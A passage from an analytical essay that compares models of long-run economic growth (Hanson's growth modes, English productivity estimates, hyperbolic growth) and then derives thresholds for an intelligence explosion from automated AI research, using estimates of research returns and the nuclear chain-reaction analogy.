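Hanson's series has 54 estimates of world product, measured as the number of people it could support at subsistence. Most come from the economic historian Brad De Long, who worked them out from population estimates. Before 10,000 BC, Hanson has only two figures, about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. They imply a doubling time of about 220,000 years. The genetic research behind them could not rule out steady exponential growth, which is much weaker than finding evidence for it.

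To join one mode to the next, Hanson combines their outputs x and y as

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is simply the sum of the two. A larger a makes the switch to the faster mode sharper, and an a close to zero makes it very slow. His preferred version has three modes:

| Mode | Doubling time | Starts to dominate | Doublings of world product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 8.9 |
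| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The fitted value of a is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which Hanson reads as a sign that the two competed for the same land and labour. The value is only 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, which he attributes to farming and industry helping each other.

With these values, the growth rate takes about 2,400 years to move from one-tenth to nine-tenths of the way between the old and new rates in the transition to farming. The same change takes about 430 years in the transition to industry, from roughly 1806 to 2234. In Hanson's preferred model, the Industrial Revolution is about half finished, and growth should still be speeding up towards a doubling every 6.3 years.

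That has not happened so far. The fitted values imply that world output should have grown by about 5.4 percent a year between 2000 and 2019, but it grew by about 3.7 percent. The model's forecast was also inaccurate in Hanson's own test. When he fitted it to data up to 1900, it predicted a 22-fold increase in world product over the twentieth century, but the actual increase was 37-fold. An alternative model, a sum of four exponentials, predicted a 35-fold increase.

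Both of Hanson's models fit the full series much better than a hyperbola does, with average errors of 1.7 and 1.8 percent against 10 percent. But each has eight adjustable parameters and a simple hyperbola has at most three, so they should fit more closely. The second-fastest of the four exponentials, with a doubling time of 58 years, is hard to match to anything in history. Hanson suspects it only smooths the change from farming to industry.

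Why the faster modes did not start sooner also needs an explanation, since people would presumably have wanted faster growth. The simplest explanation Hanson offers is that a faster mode needs an economy of some minimum size, density or level of technology. Growth within each mode then brings the economy to the threshold for the next, much as population growth does in Galor and Weil's model. Hanson does not say what sets the minimum size, and his equations do not determine it.

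### When English growth began

England is the best place to look for evidence that the Industrial Revolution was a change of regime, but the record there is more gradual than the word "revolution" suggests. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley lowered earlier estimates of British growth, partly by giving the fastest-growing industries a smaller weight in the total. Galor cites their 1992 work as evidence that productivity rose gradually, and against the idea that a single shock pushed the economy out of its Malthusian state.

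The weighting matters because a dramatic change in a small industry barely affects a national total. If cotton is 2 percent of the economy and grows by 8 percent a year while everything else grows by 0.6 percent, the whole economy grows by only 0.75 percent. After forty years at these rates, cotton makes up about a quarter of the economy, and the whole economy grows by 2.5 percent a year. A sudden change in one industry therefore appears in the national figures as a long, smooth acceleration.

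Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870. Wages alone are a poor guide to productivity because plague caused large swings in population. When an epidemic kills half the workers, the survivors have twice as much land each and earn more, even though technology has not improved. If land's share of output is one half, wages rise by 41 percent. Bouscasse and colleagues therefore estimated how wages respond to population, and attributed to productivity only the wage changes that population could not explain.

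They found no productivity growth before 1600, then growth of 2 percent a decade until 1800 and 5 percent a decade between 1810 and 1860. Those rates compound to about 49 percent over the first two centuries and 28 percent over the fifty years from 1810. Growth began almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, in which Parliament gained power over the Crown, so the reforms that followed 1688 cannot have started it.

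Several revisions of the study have kept the date of 1600 but changed the size of the later acceleration. Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) quotes an early version in which modest growth gave way to "a rapid acceleration" after 1810. Bouscasse and colleagues' slides from November 2022 show only a slight increase in 1760, while the March 2023 version has growth doubling around 1770.

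| Version | First phase, percent per decade | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4, from 1600 to 1810 | rapid acceleration |
| November 2022 | 3, from 1600 | 4, from 1760 |
| March 2023 | 3, from 1600 to 1760 | 6, from 1770 |
| 2025 | 2, from 1600 to 1800 | 5, from 1810 to 1860 |

Anyone who wants to know whether productivity growth jumped during the Industrial Revolution is asking about the least stable number in the study.

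Bouscasse and colleagues also found that wages could stay away from their Malthusian level for long periods before the Industrial Revolution, because the feedback from population growth was weak. A country could therefore be comfortably above subsistence for generations without having escaped the Malthusian trap, which makes it harder to date the escape from incomes alone.

A steady state can disappear and still leave a gradual historical record. In the numerical version of Galor and Weil's model, once G passes the threshold at 10.1, schooling takes six generations, or at least 150 years, to reach five years. The equation changes qualitatively at the threshold, but people living through the transition would see each generation somewhat better educated than the last.

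### Breaks or steady acceleration?

The remaining possibility is that nothing special happened around 1800. If growth had been accelerating since the beginning of farming, as in Kremer's model, the Industrial Revolution was simply when growth became fast enough for people to notice.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) rejects what he calls the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, the claim that the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He thinks the early data are too poor to support it, and he collects radiocarbon studies suggesting that farming brought separate accelerations in different regions.

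Galor's population figures show the difficulty. He puts world population at 2.4 million in 10,000 BC, 188 million in AD 1, 295 million in 1000, nearly half a billion in 1500 and just under a billion in 1800. The average growth rates between those dates are as follows:

| Period | Population growth per year |
|---|---|
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.044% |
| AD 1 to 1000 | 0.045% |
| 1000 to 1500 | about 0.10% |
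| 1500 to 1800 | about 0.23% |

If the growth rate had always been proportional to population, a curve that matches the rise from AD 1 to 1800 would need about 170,000 years to go from 2.4 million people to 188 million, but the actual rise took 10,000 years. Errors in the early figures are unlikely to explain the difference, because the population in 10,000 BC would have to have been about 34 million. Growth after the start of farming was therefore much faster than the curve predicts for such a small population, as it would be if farming had begun a new regime.

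Exact proportionality is a strict version of the hypothesis, however. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman argues that the excess exponent ε only has to be above zero, not equal to one. An ε of about a quarter would fit Galor's figures for 10,000 BC, AD 1 and 1800. The growth rate would then rise by about 19 percent with each doubling of population, the singularity would come much later, and early growth could be relatively fast.

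The table also counts against a strict version of growth modes. The population growth rate was the same before and after AD 1, as a farming mode requires, but it had more than quintupled by the period from 1500 to 1800. Galor and Weil report a similar pattern for total output in western Europe, which grew by 0.3 percent a year from 1500 to 1700 and by 0.6 percent from 1700 to 1820. Output doubles in about 230 years at the first rate and 116 at the second, compared with 909 years in Hanson's farming mode. His model can fit this pattern only because its transition to industry is so slow that, over the centuries before 1800, it is hard to distinguish from steady acceleration.

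Over the very long run, the two descriptions also agree. Each of Hanson's modes lasted about eight doublings of world product, and each transition halved the doubling time about seven and a half times. The growth rate therefore rose roughly as the 0.9 power of output, which is nearly Kremer's hyperbola, but in steps. The descriptions differ on whether the growth rate was constant or rising between steps, where the data are worst. An average over 10,000 years can't show which it was.

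Growth since 1800 is much better measured than earlier growth, and it is hard to reconcile with steady acceleration. American income per person has grown at a roughly constant rate, when under steady acceleration its growth should have sped up. Britain is a less clear case, since its income per person roughly doubled in the nineteenth century and rose fivefold in the twentieth. Supporters of steady acceleration answer that falling birth rates broke the feedback loop between technology and population. That explanation is reasonable, but it implies that the economy did change regime, only later and for a different reason.

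Statistics cannot settle the matter either. Roodman points out that almost any curve will fit if its errors can follow any pattern, and that most people who compare these models, including Hanson, never specify how the errors should behave. When Roodman fitted his own model to data up to 1700, it gave the level of output reached by 1820 a probability of about one in ten, which makes that level mildly surprising. He accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, but he has not seen a simple set of equations that produces such episodes.

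Garfinkel himself thinks that growth before modern times was more likely an irregular mess, with a rough upper limit in each era, than a series of clean exponentials. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* likewise allows that growth before industry may have been "pretty chaotic". This seems the fairest reading of the early record, though it also predicts the least. If growth fluctuated widely below a ceiling, its average over several thousand years could look like a smooth exponential or part of a hyperbola.

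A participant in the same discussion suggests why farming might still be a real break. Total food is the food people find plus the food they make. If the amount they find is roughly constant and the amount they make grows, the growth rate of the total changes quickly once farming supplies much of it. The Industrial Revolution has many candidate causes, and no single one gives such a clear reason for a break.

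### Predictions that separate the models

All the models produce a long quiet period followed by faster growth, so the overall shape of the curve is a poor way to choose between them. But each model also makes a prediction that the others do not.

| Model | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Galor and Weil | Schooling starts to rise when technical change passes a critical speed, and stays high even if population later falls somewhat |
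| Hansen and Prescott | Output growth rises because production needs less land, without faster progress in either method |
| Hanson | Growth is constant between transitions, and the new rate appears first in a small part of the economy |
| Steady acceleration | Growth depends only on the size or technology already reached, with no special date |

According to Galor and Weil, average schooling in England rose from 2.3 years for people born between 1801 and 1805 to 5.2 for those born in 1852–56 and 9.1 for those born around 1900. Births per thousand women of childbearing age fell from 153.6 in the 1870s to 109.0 in the first decade of the twentieth century. The order of events fits the later part of the theory, in which fast technical change leads parents to have fewer, better-educated children.

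Galor's theory fits the earlier part less well. Productivity growth began around 1600, two centuries before mass schooling, so schooling cannot have started it. Population is not an obvious cause either, because England had roughly as many people before the Black Death, when productivity was not growing, as it did in 1600. Galor could reply that inventions cross borders, so the relevant population is that of Europe or the whole Old World. That may be right, but English data would then be only a weak test of this part of the theory.

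The theory is also hard to test because it is compatible with a rising, constant or falling return to education. Industry's demand for educated workers, which sets off the rise in schooling in the theory, would tend to raise the premium they earn. But Galor notes that the premium need not have risen, because governments were making schooling cheaper at the same time.

Hansen and Prescott's prediction fits the evidence better. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the increase in output growth during the Industrial Revolution to the falling importance of land in production, which is the mechanism in "Malthus to Solow", and a smaller part to faster productivity growth. But productivity growth still rose from zero to 2 and then 5 percent a decade, and "Malthus to Solow" can't explain that rise because it fixes the rate of progress in advance. The estimates suggest that people began inventing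 faster and also became less dependent on land, and no single model here explains both changes.

Hanson looked for a small part of the economy that had reached the new growth rate before the whole economy did, and found one in science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world product was doubling about once a century. World product later reached a doubling time of about 15 years too. The match is suggestive, but he looked for it after the fact. He acknowledges that most fast-growing activities slow down before they can raise the whole economy's growth rate to their own. An observer in 1750 could not have known that journals, rather than something else then growing quickly, would indicate the economy's later growth rate.

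The prediction about falling population has not had a proper test. In the numerical example, an economy that has reached seven years of schooling keeps at least six if G falls back to 8, because the educated steady state still exists at that value. If populations decline over this century, fast growth could continue for some time in Galor and Weil's model. In Kremer's simpler account, growth would slow as soon as population fell, because nothing would replace the missing researchers.

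### Forecasting from two transitions

If growth has changed mode before, it might do so again. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains that someone who believes in steady acceleration should expect the growth rate to keep rising, while someone who believes in modes should expect it to stay the same until a new, possibly much faster mode begins.

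Hanson assumed that the next transition would resemble the earlier ones. Each mode in his preferred model grew about 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before, and repeating those ratios gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In his illustration, the new mode raises the growth rate in 2041 to 6 percent above its usual value. Six years later, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

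Much of the agreement between the ratios, which Hanson calls "remarkably precise", depends on his choices. One of the three ratios compares hunting with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years, which is not economic growth. Another uses the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy has never reached. With the recent doubling time of about 19 years, industry grows only 48 times as fast as farming did, and another speed-up of that size would give a doubling time of about five months. Hanson's sum of four exponentials gives anything from two and a half weeks to four years.

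His dates vary even more. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings of world product as the hunting or farming mode, the next transition would have come in 1976 or 1996. Counting the doublings differently moves the date to 2067 or 2075, and a comparison with brain size gives 2072 or 2120.

In the same year as the first version of that paper, Hanson reached another date by a different method. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) uses a model of saving and investment, with a growth rate per person of

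g = (3σ − n)/(1 − σ)

where growth rates are in percent, n is population growth and σ is the share of income people save, divided by the share of an investment's benefits that the investor keeps. Growth goes to infinity as σ approaches 1. Hanson estimates that σ was 0.34 in 1825, 0.50 in 1905 and 0.68 in 1995, and extending the trend takes it to 1 around 2150. He doubted that any single technology could bring the date much closer, because it would have to improve the return on even the worst investment that anyone makes.

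If the sequence of modes continues, it also leads to infinite output in a finite time. Suppose that the next mode doubles output every 2.3 weeks, and that each mode lasts for eight doublings before giving way to one 150 times faster. The next mode then lasts about 18 weeks. The one after it doubles output every 2.6 hours and lasts less than a day, and the third is over in minutes. World output reaches infinity about 19 weeks after the first of these modes begins. Roodman remarks that people who reject the hyperbola in favor of growth modes can end up predicting a singularity anyway. Hanson expects physical limits to stop the sequence well before that.

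A simpler forecast from the past transitions assumes only that a new mode is equally likely to begin during any doubling of world output, with an unknown probability. Hunting lasted 8.9 doublings and farming 7.6, and industry has lasted about 10 so far. With a standard prior that favours no particular probability, the median wait is another 11 doublings, or about 210 years at the recent growth rate. The 90 percent range runs from 13 years to about 1,750 years.

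The long end of that range would require world output to grow by a factor of about 5 × 10²⁷, so physical limits are a much stronger reason to rule it out than the evidence from two past transitions. At the short end, the same calculation gives about a 14 percent chance that a new mode begins within the next two doublings, or roughly 38 years. A forecaster who thinks the chance is much higher needs evidence about a particular technology, because past transitions alone cannot justify a higher estimate.

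## The threshold in automated research

The usual candidate for such a technology is AI that can do AI research. I. J. Good, a British statistician, gave the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

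"Unquestionably" is too strong, because Good's argument needs a further premise about how much improvement each improvement makes possible. Suppose every machine designs a better successor, but each improvement is half as large as the one before. If the first improvement is worth 10 points on some scale, all the later ones together add only another 10. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that the explosion may not follow if ideas get harder to find or if something else limits the feedback loop.

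### The chain reaction

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared self-improving AI with a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. The multiplication factor k is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1, as in the branching process where each idea prompts further ideas. For AI, k is the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to.

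Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago took a pile of uranium and graphite across this threshold in December 1942. At k = 1.0006, each generation of fissions was 0.06 percent larger than the last, so a doubling took about 1,150 generations. Most neutrons cause a fission within about a thousandth of a second. If all of them did, the pile's power would have doubled in little more than a second. The doubling actually took about two minutes, because roughly 0.65 percent of the neutrons come from fission fragments that decay some seconds later. These delayed neutrons lengthen the average generation to about a tenth of a second.

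The delay gave Fermi's team plenty of time to push the control rods back in. It would not have helped at a k above about 1.0065, where the fast neutrons can sustain the reaction without the delayed ones. At k = 1.01, the power would double about five times a second. The speed of a runaway depends on how far k exceeds 1 and on how long each generation takes. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes generation time as a neglected parameter in the AI debate.

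A pile below the threshold still amplifies stray neutrons from outside. Each one leads to 1/(1 − k) fissions on average, the same formula as for the chains of ideas.

The comparison fails in one respect, though. With k fixed above 1, a pile's power grows exponentially, at a constant rate. AI capability has already grown roughly exponentially for years with people doing the research, so crossing the threshold in automated research would mean that the growth rate itself starts to rise.

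### Deriving the threshold

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) derives this threshold from the idea production function, dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β). Its 22 authors include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

Let A be the quality of AI software, and suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research labour L is then proportional to A, and substituting this into the idea production function gives

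dA/dt = c A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. The growth rate is cA^(λ−β), which rises with A if λ is greater than β. Writing r for the ratio λ/β, the condition is r > 1. The excess exponent ε equals λ − β, so any r above 1 leads to a singularity in the equation.

As before, progress accelerates when a doubling of software adds more research effort than the next doubling requires. The ratio r is also the number of times software eventually doubles for each doubling of research effort, if effort keeps doubling at a steady pace. Under full automation, each doubling of software also doubles research effort, so r plays much the same role as k in the pile, with doublings in place of neutrons.

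Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give r ≈ 1.39 and ε = 0.39. With these values, the research effort needed to keep progress steady rises by 65 percent with each doubling of software, while the number of AI researchers rises by 100 percent. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly the time software improvements have been taking to double the efficiency of AI training, progress becomes ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

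The same equation reaches infinity at 19 months, so the tenfold speed-up comes when nine-tenths of that time has passed. By then the software is about 370 times as efficient as at the start. Chan and colleagues say that the equation breaks down in the limit. If the software's efficiency could improve only a hundredfold, the equation would break down even before the tenfold speed-up.

A more immediate problem is that the 17-month figure is based on full automation starting at today's pace of progress, even though automation would also increase the number of researchers. Frontier AI companies currently employ thousands. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. An AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million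 researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for error.

If the number of researchers rose from 2,000 to 2 million overnight, an exponent of 1.40 would make progress about 16,000 times as fast. That is hard to believe, if only because the new researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. An exponent fitted to gradual growth is unlikely to hold for a thousandfold jump. The jump also matters whatever the value of r. Even with r below 1, progress would speed up by a large factor and then gradually slow down, and the first months might look very much like an intelligence explosion to people outside the company.

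### When machines do part of the research

Full automation is an extreme case. To see what happens before it, suppose that machines do a share s of research tasks and a fixed number of people do the rest. The Cobb-Douglas formula, which economists often use to combine inputs, makes total research effort proportional to A^s. The growth equation becomes

dA/dt = c A^(1+sλ−β)

and growth accelerates once sλ is greater than β. The critical share is β/λ, or 1/r, which is 0.72 with the values above.

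The table illustrates this equation and is not a forecast. Every case starts at a growth rate of 0.154 a month, which *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) derives from a 4.5-month doubling time.

| Share automated (s) | Excess exponent (ε) | Change in the growth rate | Singularity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.31 | halves in 21 months | never |
| 0.70 | −0.03 | halves in 216 months | never |
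| 0.75 | 0.04 | doubles in 81 months | 162 months |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | doubles in 30 months | 59 months |
| 1.00 | 0.39 | doubles in 8 months | 17 months |

As before, crossing the threshold makes little difference at first. After a year, software is growing by 0.146 a month at 70 percent automation and 0.166 at 75 percent. The large difference is between 75 percent and full automation, so someone who expects a sudden acceleration has to argue that automation will go well past the threshold fairly quickly.

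The table also keeps the number of human researchers fixed. If it grows at a rate n instead, software growth below the threshold settles at

g = λ(1 − s) n / (β − sλ)

The steady rate is 1.4n without automation, 2.3n when machines do half the tasks and 14n when they do 70 percent. As in a pile just below k = 1, a loop that cannot sustain itself can still greatly amplify growth from outside. The steady rate takes longer to reach as s rises, so a company automating its research quickly would probably never settle at any of these values.

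The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes that more machine work can make up for scarce human work without limit, which makes partial automation look more effective than it would be if the remaining human tasks were bottlenecks. In that case, the critical share could be much closer to 1.

### A reproduction number for research

Several recent models derive the same threshold in other terms. The closest to the chain reaction is Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, who calculates a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

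χa/σ

Here a is the gain in research productivity from a small improvement in AI capability, χ is the fraction of that gain that still benefits the next system after testing, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress becomes harder. In the partly automated laboratory above, χa corresponds to sλ and σ to β, so the reproduction number is sr, and growth accelerates when sr exceeds 1.

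More money or more people speed up research without changing this ratio, because they scale the feedback and the growing difficulty equally. The speed of progress is therefore not evidence of whether the loop has crossed its threshold. At s = 0.75, the reproduction number is 1.04. In Burtsev's approximation, a small lead in capability then takes about 13 years to grow by a factor of 2.7, and a half-year delay between an improvement and its use in research roughly doubles that time.

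Burtsev also simulates the path from today's AI to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then to superintelligence, changing only the gain a between runs. As AI improves, χ and the difficulty of further progress both increase, so the reproduction number first rises and then falls. The peak values below follow from his formula.

| Gain (a) | Highest reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
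|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Burtsev chose 24 years for the run without feedback to match expert surveys, and none of the other parameters comes from data. The dates are therefore not predictions, but the pattern is informative. The run with a = 3 reaches superintelligence 71 years sooner than the run without feedback, even though it is above the threshold only briefly, and well before AGI. The dates vary smoothly with a, so a run with a = 2.8 would reach superintelligence only slightly later, although its reproduction number would stay below 1 throughout. Most of the acceleration therefore comes from strong feedback rather than from crossing the threshold.

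The threshold also stays the same when progress is random. Li and colleagues replace smooth progress with separate ideas that arrive at random, more often as the software improves. They prove that an explosion in their model is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, so chance affects only the date. With ε = 0.39, if each idea improves the software by 10 percent, their formulas put the singularity at 17 months, with a standard deviation of 2.3 months. If each idea doubles it, the figures are 19 months and 7 months.

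### Loops through other companies and industries

A feedback loop can also run through more than one company. Suppose each of two AI companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own research, and what it learns from the other adds 0.4. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three developers, all below the threshold, share their advances freely, and superintelligence follows AGI after 2.8 years. In a scenario with secretive companies, it takes 6.1 years, even though one of them starts exactly at its own threshold. These numbers are also illustrative, but they are a reason not to judge the state of the loop from one company's internal data.

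Davidson and colleagues apply similar mathematics to research sectors. Their general condition is that growth is explosive if the largest eigenvalue of a matrix exceeds 1. The matrix records how strongly each technology or stock of capital speeds up the growth of every other, and its largest eigenvalue measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops.

A case with two sectors is easier to follow. Suppose that AI researchers work on both software and chips, and that their number is proportional to the quality of the software times the quality of the chips. If the machines' shares of research are s₁ and s₂ and the returns ratios are r₁ and r₂, growth accelerates when

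s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ > 1

If software has r₁ = 0.8, even full automation of software research contributes only 0.8, which is below the threshold. Chip research responds much more strongly to extra effort. Jones's figures imply a ratio of about five for chips, so automating just 5 percent of chip research adds 0.25 and brings the total to 1.05, above the threshold.

Davidson and colleagues find something similar in a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and only 5 percent automation in other sectors, their model reaches a singularity within six years. The six years depend on the assumed speed of progress as well as on the threshold. With a total of 1.05, progress would accelerate very slowly from a low starting rate. Better chip designs also don't contribute to the feedback loop until the chips are manufactured.

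The economy as a whole forms another feedback loop, because higher output can pay for more research and equipment. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) includes a case in which technological progress is itself automated, and growth diverges once automation passes a critical level.

A stripped-down economy shows where such a level can come from. Suppose that machines do a share s of the work of producing goods, that people save a fixed part of output to build more machines, and that research effort rises in proportion to output. A 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by 1 percent at first. Some of the extra output becomes new machines, which raise output further, and the total gain eventually comes to 1/(1 − s) percent. Growth accelerates if this multiplier outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which requires

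s > 1 − r

When r is one third, the economy-wide figure, the critical share is two-thirds. This helps explain why economists who start from the same pessimistic estimate of r can reach opposite conclusions. Growth stays steady if only research is automated, but becomes explosive if most of production is automated as well. The second case requires much more, since robots would have to do most physical work.

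### Estimates of the returns ratio

If software is the only loop, the outcome depends on whether r is above 1. Researchers usually estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the available estimates and thought that r for AI software was probably close to or above 1. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same report as evidence that software progress would slow with a fixed human workforce. The two findings are compatible because the second requires only that β be positive.

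Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced the main estimates of r in 2025 from historical data on three subfields of AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is much wider than that range. The table gives the 90 percent credible interval for each subfield and converts its two ends into the critical share of automation, 1/r.

| 90 percent interval for r | Critical share at the low end | Critical share at the high end |
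|---|---|---|
| 0.38 to 2.71 | none | 0.37 |
| 0.73 to 2.09 | none | 0.48 |
| 1.07 to 3.21 | 0.94 | 0.31 |

In two of the three subfields, the data could mean that even full automation would not start an acceleration, or that one would begin when machines do less than half the work.

Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the different authors who published papers in a field. Suppose software efficiency doubles every 12 months and the number of authors every 17 months, so r appears to be 1.4. If researchers in neighbouring fields also contributed, and the true workforce doubled every 12 months, r would be only 1. Defining the field too broadly can instead make r appear too low.

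The value λ = 1.40 is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their discoveries by 2.6, whereas economists usually expect discoveries to less than double because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Growing computing power may explain the difference. Compute grew rapidly during the period that Ho and Whitfill studied, and some improvements have their full effect only on large computers. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind most language models, whose advantage is large at high levels of compute but fairly small at low levels. If the estimates attribute to researchers gains that required more compute, λ and r are both too high.

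This seems the most serious weakness, because compute by definition stays roughly fixed in a software explosion. A small bias could also move the central estimate across the threshold. For example, lowering λ to 1 while keeping β at 1.01 would bring r down to 0.99, although a proper re-estimate would probably change β as well, since the data constrain the ratio better than either exponent.

Other errors make the estimates too low. Most leave out improvements in the tools that let models act on a computer and in post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its main training. Smarter AI might also add more to research than a count of workers suggests, if no number of mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant one.

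The argument that better software means more researchers works best when A measures inference efficiency, or how little compute a finished model needs to run. The estimates of r instead use training efficiency, or how little compute it takes to produce a model. To apply them, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". These equations are also untested at the speeds in question, because economists have checked them only against growth rates of a few percent a year.

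Even a precise value of r would not determine how quickly progress accelerates. Halving both λ and β keeps r at 1.39 but lowers ε from 0.39 to 0.195. This moves the singularity from 17 to 33 months away, and software would have to become about 134,000 times as efficient, rather than 370 times, before progress was ten times as fast.

Li and colleagues prove that if ε could be just above zero, the average wait for an explosion is infinite, even when an explosion is certain. Suppose ε is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.78, and growth starts at 0.154 a month. The median wait is about 17 months, but there is a 10 percent chance of waiting more than seven years and a 1 percent chance of waiting more than 69 years. Averaging explosion dates from different scenarios is therefore of little use, because the result mostly depends on how many slow scenarios the forecaster happened to include.

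### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop as it operates today, with people still doing much of the work. They use elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If several loops feed the same quantity, their strengths add up, and progress accelerates by itself when the sum exceeds 1.

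In their baseline model, better software affects further progress in two ways. It changes how hard the next idea is to find, and it helps research by making AI more capable. The strengths of these effects in the idea production function are 1 − β and sλ, respectively. They sum to more than 1 exactly when sλ exceeds β, which is the same threshold as before.

To apply it, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors whose product must exceed 1:

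- the return to research, which is r, but with computing power counted as a research input alongside labour;
- the increase in research effort when AI becomes more capable;
- the increase in capability when software becomes more efficient.

Cunningham and colleagues set the first factor to 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and rises by one point for roughly every 15 percent improvement in software efficiency. With the first factor at 1, each point has to raise research productivity by about 15 percent for the loop to sustain itself. They calculate from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work that each point has raised research productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the loop is currently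 too weak to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

These figures imply a loop strength of about 0.6, well below the threshold of 1. A loop that stayed at that strength would eventually multiply the growth from extra staff and chips by about 2.4. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic became 1.9 times as fast is therefore compatible with a loop below the threshold.

The distance below the threshold depends heavily on the rate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of this rate, and the table shows the result of repeating their calculation with each one, leaving everything else unchanged.

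| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (training at small scale) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (training at frontier scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (their choice) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all methods) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times (all methods, a 2026 estimate) | 2.10 | 7% |

With the last estimate, a gain of 9 percent per point would already be enough. This is not a good reason to think that the threshold has been crossed, because research inputs may also have grown faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. But the published estimates differ by more than the gap between 9 and 15 percent, so a different estimate could easily overturn the finding that the loop is too weak today.

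The 9 percent is doubtful as well. Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate it, based on how much a smarter system is worth compared with more systems. Older estimates imply that one index point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. They multiply this by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers to get the increase in total research effort. No AI company publishes that share, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low. If it were 10 percent, an index point would add only 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort.

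Both methods could be roughly right only if AI companies already spent 30 to 60 percent of their research budgets on running AI researchers. Otherwise, engineers may be overestimating how much AI helps them, speeding up their work may help research as a whole less than it seems to, or the older estimates may be out of date. By the second method, the loop could reach its threshold only if that share rose to at least half, and at the low end of the estimates even the whole budget would fall just short. AI companies could publish the share, which is an ordinary accounting figure, and this would narrow the disagreement considerably.

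Crossing the threshold might also have less effect outside AI research than the word "explosion" suggests. The loop needs only the skills that improve AI software, such as optimising code that a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress in these narrow skills could accelerate without similar progress in the broader abilities that matter for most of the economy, for example because training data for those abilities remained scarce. A company would then have crossed the threshold, but economic growth might hardly change.

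## Delays, bottlenecks and ceilings

In the idea production function, an improvement speeds up research as soon as somebody finds it. In practice, a company has to test the improvement, train a model with it and start using that model, which can take months. The equation also leaves out most of what research needs besides researchers, and it sets no limit on how good software can become.

### When each round takes time

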